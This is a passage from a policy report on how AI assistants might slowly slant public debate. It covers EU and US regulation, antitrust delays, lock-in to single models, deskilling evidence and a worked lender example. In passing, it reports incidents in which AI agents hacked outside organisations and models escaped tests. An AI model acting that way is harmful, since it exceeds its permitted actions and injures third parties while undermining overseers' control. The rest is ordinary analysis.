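| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it reach a gradual slant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | In force | Rarely, because it requires significant harm |
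| EU duties on harmful manipulation | Enforceable since 2 August 2026, for the most advanced models | Possibly, if regulators interpret them broadly |
| EU transparency rules | In force since 2 August 2026 | Only by telling people that AI is involved |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Only in certain uses, such as grading students |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | No, it concerns catastrophic risks |
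| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Only if the auditors look for it |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Under way | Only through harm to consumers or deception |
| Google search remedies | Partly in effect, under appeal | Indirectly, by helping rivals |

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that favours the accountability framing would almost certainly be legal, because each letter does very little harm and the town's debate suffers only when many parents send similar ones.

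The Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models come closer to addressing AI influence. Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The code lists harmful manipulation alongside chemical and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations, including through long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. That could cover much of what worries researchers about assistants, but "strategic" suggests somebody is pursuing a goal, and a slant picked up from training data may not serve anyone's goal. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code.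 Meta didn't sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

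The training-data summaries could eventually help with attribution by showing whether several models learned from the same sources. The rest of the Commission's publicly known enforcement mostly concerns security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Even on security, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Commission may also have asked privately about manipulation, but nothing public suggests that gradual influence is a priority.

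The transparency rules affect far more people. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and AI-made content must carry marks that software can read. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, telling people that a message came from AI did not significantly change how persuasive it was, so the notices alone may not do much. The marks could be more useful if developers relied on them to keep AI-written text out of training data, which would weaken the feedback loop. But a parent who rewrites a few sentences or copies the letter into an email may remove the mark without knowing it.

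The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. They cover uses such as deciding school admissions and grading students, as well as systems intended to influence votes, but not a general assistant whose slant nobody intended. Some organisations will have to assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft template for that assessment.

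American laws are narrower. California's law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race and sex. Neither law requires an auditor to read a letter about school tests.

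The White House accord is broader but weaker. Leaders of several AI companies promised to have outside auditors examine their models, but the accord isn't legally binding. A day after they signed it, news broke that the FTC was investigating the industry (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC expects to demand documents and testimony (NDTV Profit, *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*). It has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it might be able to act if a company advertised an assistant as neutral while knowing it wasn't. It would have a much weaker case against a company that made no such promise.

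### Delay and capture

The Google search case shows how slowly the law can move compared with AI. The US Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and issued the final judgment in December 2025. The judgment requires Google to share search data with qualified competitors, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that the sharing had not begun by May 2026 because officials were still working out the details. Google has appealed, and both sides have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

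The market changed in the meantime. Google argues that AI companies should not receive the data because their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers. It has also added AI answers to its search results. The judgment limits default contracts to one year but still lets Google pay to be the default for both search and AI services (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). The judge accepted that no other company could outbid Google. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini into its Siri assistant. In October 2026, state governments asked the appeals court to ban payments for search defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

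The Google case is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The court needed years of evidence to find that Google had a monopoly, and people had begun to get their answers in a different way before the remedy took full effect. Even a complete victory against Google would only help rivals compete, and wouldn't require any of them to frame school tests differently.

Regulators can also become too close to the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. A commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers with little expertise in AI turn to the leading companies for help and end up with "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". A large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more users than a newcomer can. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned big AI companies against promoting rules that only they can meet, according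 to *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026) in the Russian newspaper MK. If such rules drove out smaller rivals, a law meant to limit AI influence could leave more people using the same few assistants.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to choose rules carefully, because some rules weaken the leading companies. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman proposes laws that would make it easier to switch suppliers, stop infrastructure companies from favouring their own products, and provide public cloud computing. He also warns that powerful companies try to prevent regulation, so they may well oppose these measures. The EU reduces the burden on small developers by applying its heaviest duties only to the most advanced models.

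Regulators also depend on the companies for evidence. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check them. The EU has started to do so, appointing a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But Marciniak notes that researchers without large-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about leading models. He also argues that people find it harder to contest an automated decision when the data, documentation and expertise are spread across several suppliers. If a school district bought its reporting software from one company, which rented a model from another, the board might not know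 whom to ask about a slant in the reports.

Political pressure can add to the delay. When the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. A regulator that expects this reaction to a fine for a clear breach may hesitate to start a harder case about how an AI assistant frames public debates.

### Do rules work before anyone enforces them?

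Regulators may not need to catch every offender if the prospect of enforcement changes behaviour early. In the ICML experiment, 48.2% of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban were human-written, compared with 35.4% under the looser policy, even though the trap flagged very few violations. The ban therefore influenced many more reviewers than it caught, but about half of the reviews under it still had some AI involvement.

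There are also signs of early compliance with the AI Act. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two companies told the Commission about their hacking incidents before announcing them. The Commission could not yet fine them, but they may have had reasons other than compliance, since the incidents were about to become public anyway. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the AI Office assumed in its first requests that developers had already used the grace period to prepare their documents.

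The record in the courts is less encouraging. Judges have been punishing lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and about five new cases still appear each day. Sanctions may nonetheless have made lawyers more careful. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the number of these cases stayed level, the error rate would have halved. Nobody has reliable figures for how many filings involve AI, so we can't tell whether the rate has fallen.

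Deterrence also requires people to know what they must avoid. A lawyer knows that a cited case has to exist, and a reviewer under the ICML ban knew not to use a language model. No law limits how often an assistant can describe school tests in terms of accountability, and most people would rightly object if a government tried to set such a limit. Regulators could instead require large developers to test each new version of their assistants on a fixed set of contested questions, compare it with versions from several years earlier, and publish the results. Outsiders could then see a gradual change while it was still small, and developers would know in advance that outsiders would check.

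## What happens when work depends on AI?

A regulator or board that discovers a slant in an AI assistant can tell an organisation to stop using it. That helps only if the organisation can still do its work without the assistant.

An organisation can depend on AI in general without depending on any one model, and the reverse is also possible. Staff who switch freely between four rival assistants may be unable to work if all four were unavailable. Staff who use only one supplier's software may still be able to write good reports without AI.

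When work depends on one model, changing models is expensive, which weakens competition and makes that model less likely to be replaced. Depending on AI also makes people less able to notice and correct errors, whichever model they use.

### Why some users stay with one model

Firms that use several models usually send most of their work to one. To see how long users stay with a model, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used the model, then counted how many came back in later months.

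Most groups of users shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model in the fifth month. Among GPT-4o Mini users, only those who started in July 2024, its launch month, stayed in large numbers. No group of users stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers think a model gains lasting users when it is the first to solve a problem that earlier models couldn't. Those users build their software and routines around it and have little reason to rebuild them when a similar model appears. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The researchers saw which model handled each request and when, but not what users asked for. People who try a model in its first month may also be heavier users who would have stayed longer anyway.

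The 40% may overstate loyalty too, because it includes people who left and came back and could include people who had moved most of their work elsewhere. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have a commercial interest in how people see this market. Their paper recommends that investors treat such groups as a sign of a model's lasting advantage.

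It is also too early to call these users permanent. If the groups kept shrinking at the same average rate, about 11% would remain after a year. If everyone who was going to leave had already left, 40% would remain. The data end in November 2025, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What it costs to change models

Suppose a lender uses one model to draft all its credit decisions. To change models, it would have to redo a lot of work.

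| What the lender has built up | What it must redo |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that suited the old model, and test them again |
| Stored history | Give the new model the context that the old one had from earlier work |
| Integrations | Connect the new model to customer records and other software, with new permissions |
| Staff habits | Learn what the new model does well and where it tends to go wrong |
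| Security approval | Check how the new supplier handles data, and who is liable if something fails |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, covers most of these costs and compares the R1 release with that of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Taboga thinks security and liability can matter more than a model's abilities to customers such as banks, hospitals and public authorities. Downloading model weights from the internet doesn't give these customers a supplier who signs a contract and accepts legal responsibility.

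Habits and stored history also affect which model individuals use. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to keep a four-day diary of their AI use, then interviewed them. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining themselves to another was too much trouble. One, a wildlife photographer, said he could spend a day teaching Claude about his interest in birds, but Gemini already had that information. Three traced their preferences to a strong first impression.

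Three participants also tended to blame their own prompts for poor answers. That can be sensible, but someone who always rewrites the prompt may never find out that the model is at fault. All ten participants already used at least two models, so the study probably understates how reluctant most people are to switch.

These costs don't always prevent a move. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. He also estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers had 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026, but only 23% in a week of July. Traffic to those models still almost tripled between those weeks, but total traffic grew nearly eightfold, so much of the drop in share could have come from new work going to other models rather than existing workflows moving.

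### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they look. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

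| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the doctors also found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the software didn't make up for what they had lost, or the patients had changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after the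 adjustment. She also points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of higher-risk adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

The doctors may have paid less attention because they had grown used to software that helped them look. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find an adenoma.

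A Norwegian trial found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. For both groups, the difference between the periods before and after AI could be due to chance.

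Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. Their result doesn't rule out lasting harm, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors can improve for other reasons over that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

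Doctors and other professionals may become worse at catching errors even if they keep their manual skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research showing that pilots' manual flying skills mostly survived automation, but that pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A loan officer with the same problem could still write a clear refusal letter but might not notice that the model's decision was wrong.

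### Skills that new staff never learn

An organisation can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if experienced staff leave and their replacements learn the job with AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students. When the final test allowed AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. When the test excluded AI, the difference was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the higher scores with AI did not reflect a measurable average difference in the students' own skill.

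Some experiments have found that people do worse without AI after using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help at first improved results on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. When those who had been helped then had to work alone, they did worse than people who had never had the help, and were more likely to give up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, notes that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

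The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Access to an assistant raised people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, the ones who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Still, both experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it.

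People who let AI do the work may also remember less of it, which makes it harder to check. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored higher on a coding task than students without it. But only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without it.

### A lender that can't work without its model

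An invented example shows how the two kinds of dependence affect the dampeners. Suppose the lender has 100 loan officers, and each completes 12 credit decisions a day with the model's drafts or four without them. The model treats irregular income as a warning sign, so it recommends refusing many self-employed people who earn enough over the year to repay a loan.

At first, nearly all the forces that weaken AI influence can work. The loan officers learned the job without AI, so one of them notices that the model has refused a loan to a plumber with a good income. The lender can compare the model with a rival's, or go back to drafting by hand at a third of the speed.

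After two years, the lender's prompts, software and approvals are all built around one model. A rival would have to be much better to justify switching. If the supplier replaces the model, the lender gives the new one the same prompts and examples of past decisions, including the bad refusals. But the officers can still recognise a bad refusal and overrule it.

Suppose the lender then stops training new staff to draft decisions themselves, and 15% of its officers leave each year. After five years, only about 44 of the 100 officers know how to work unaided. They could handle 176 decisions a day, about 15% of the usual 1,200. The newer officers have only seen drafts that treat irregular income as a warning sign, so these drafts look normal to them.

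Managers could easily miss this decline if they judge staff by their AI-assisted work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional help from a simulated AI. They did better with the help than they did later without it.

| Dampener | Soon after adoption | Lender tied to one model | Few staff can work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Works if rivals differ | Weak, because moving is expensive | Weak, and few staff can judge whether a rival's drafts are better |
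| Model replacement | Works if the successor differs | Weak, because old prompts and examples carry over | Weak, for the same reason |
| Staff skepticism | Works | Works | Mostly fails, because newer staff have nothing to compare the drafts with |
| Internal review | Works | Works | Works only if the reviewers can judge an application themselves |
| Regulation and outside audits | Work | Work | Can find the bias, but a ban on the model would stop most lending |

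The lender finally discovers the bias when a rejected applicant complains. An outside auditor gives the model pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant's income is steady or irregular. The model recommends refusing applicants with irregular incomes far more often. This test works even if none of the lender's staff could have drafted the decisions, but someone has to suspect a particular bias before testing for it.

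Fixing the problem is harder. The lender can tell the model to ignore irregular income, but someone has to judge whether the new drafts are better. Repayment records can't show this, because the people the lender wrongly refused never got a loan to repay. The bias has become entrenched if officers keep refusing the same applicants after the lender removes the model and dismiss evidence that these people can repay.

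The example assumes that AI triples each officer's output, which may be an overestimate. In Maier and colleagues' separate analysis of programmers' productivity, AI had a large effect in laboratory studies, but the estimated effect in companies was only 0.19 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Those studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer tools may save more time. If AI had made a lender only slightly faster, the lender could return to manual work more easily, provided its staff still knew how. But a lender that had tripled its workload would depend on AI even if its officers kept all their skills.

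### Keeping the ability to switch or stop

A routing service such as OpenRouter would make it easier for the lender to change models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open-weight models on OpenRouter could gain substantial usage within weeks, which they take as a sign that switching there is easy. But the lender would still have to rewrite its prompts, retrain its staff and get the new supplier through a security review. It could keep these preparations up to date by always sending a small share of its decisions to a second model. Even 5% would be 60 decisions a day. It could also have both models draft some of the same decisions and ask officers to review the disagreements, though this wouldn't reveal a bias that both models shared.

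Data portability, the ability to take stored information to another supplier, would reduce the history users lose when they switch. Pyo and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a "task card" that records the goals, constraints and earlier AI outputs for a piece of work so that a new model can continue it. Like a saved conversation, the card could also carry over the old model's influence, for instance in a summary that describes a self-employed applicant as risky. The lender would do better to keep original applications and repayment records separate from anything a model wrote about them.

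Neither routing nor portability helps staff who can't work without AI. For them, the best-supported measure is to change how they learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice results but lowered their later scores without AI. A version designed as a tutor largely prevented the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of the work to AI when feedback prompted them to think about their own learning. Such designs can protect learning, but that paper notes that it is harder to raise people's skills above the level they would have reached without AI.

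Regular practice without AI may not be enough to maintain people's performance without it. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was reduced attention, they may have needed feedback on their results as well as practice. The lender could test its officers without AI and tell them which bad refusals they missed.

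Unaided tests can also show managers who still has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. The paper suggests that qualifying for contests that ban AI selects people who have used it to support their practice. If so, such tests could help identify skilled people, but this doesn't show that taking them improves skill.

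Finally, the lender could keep some fallback staff who always work without AI. Ten officers could together draft 40 decisions a day by hand, far too few to replace the model but enough to check it. Suppose a fifth of applicants are self-employed, and the model recommends refusing 30% of them where unaided officers would refuse 20%. Comparing the officers' decisions on about 290 self-employed applicants with the model's on another 290 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The officers would see about eight such applicants a day, so they would need just over seven weeks to reach 290.

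The lender would give up 80 decisions a day, or about 7% of its output, to keep this team. It would also have to train replacements by hand and keep them from adopting the model's tendencies. If its rivals had no such team, the lender would be under pressure to cut it, especially after several years in which the team found nothing wrong.
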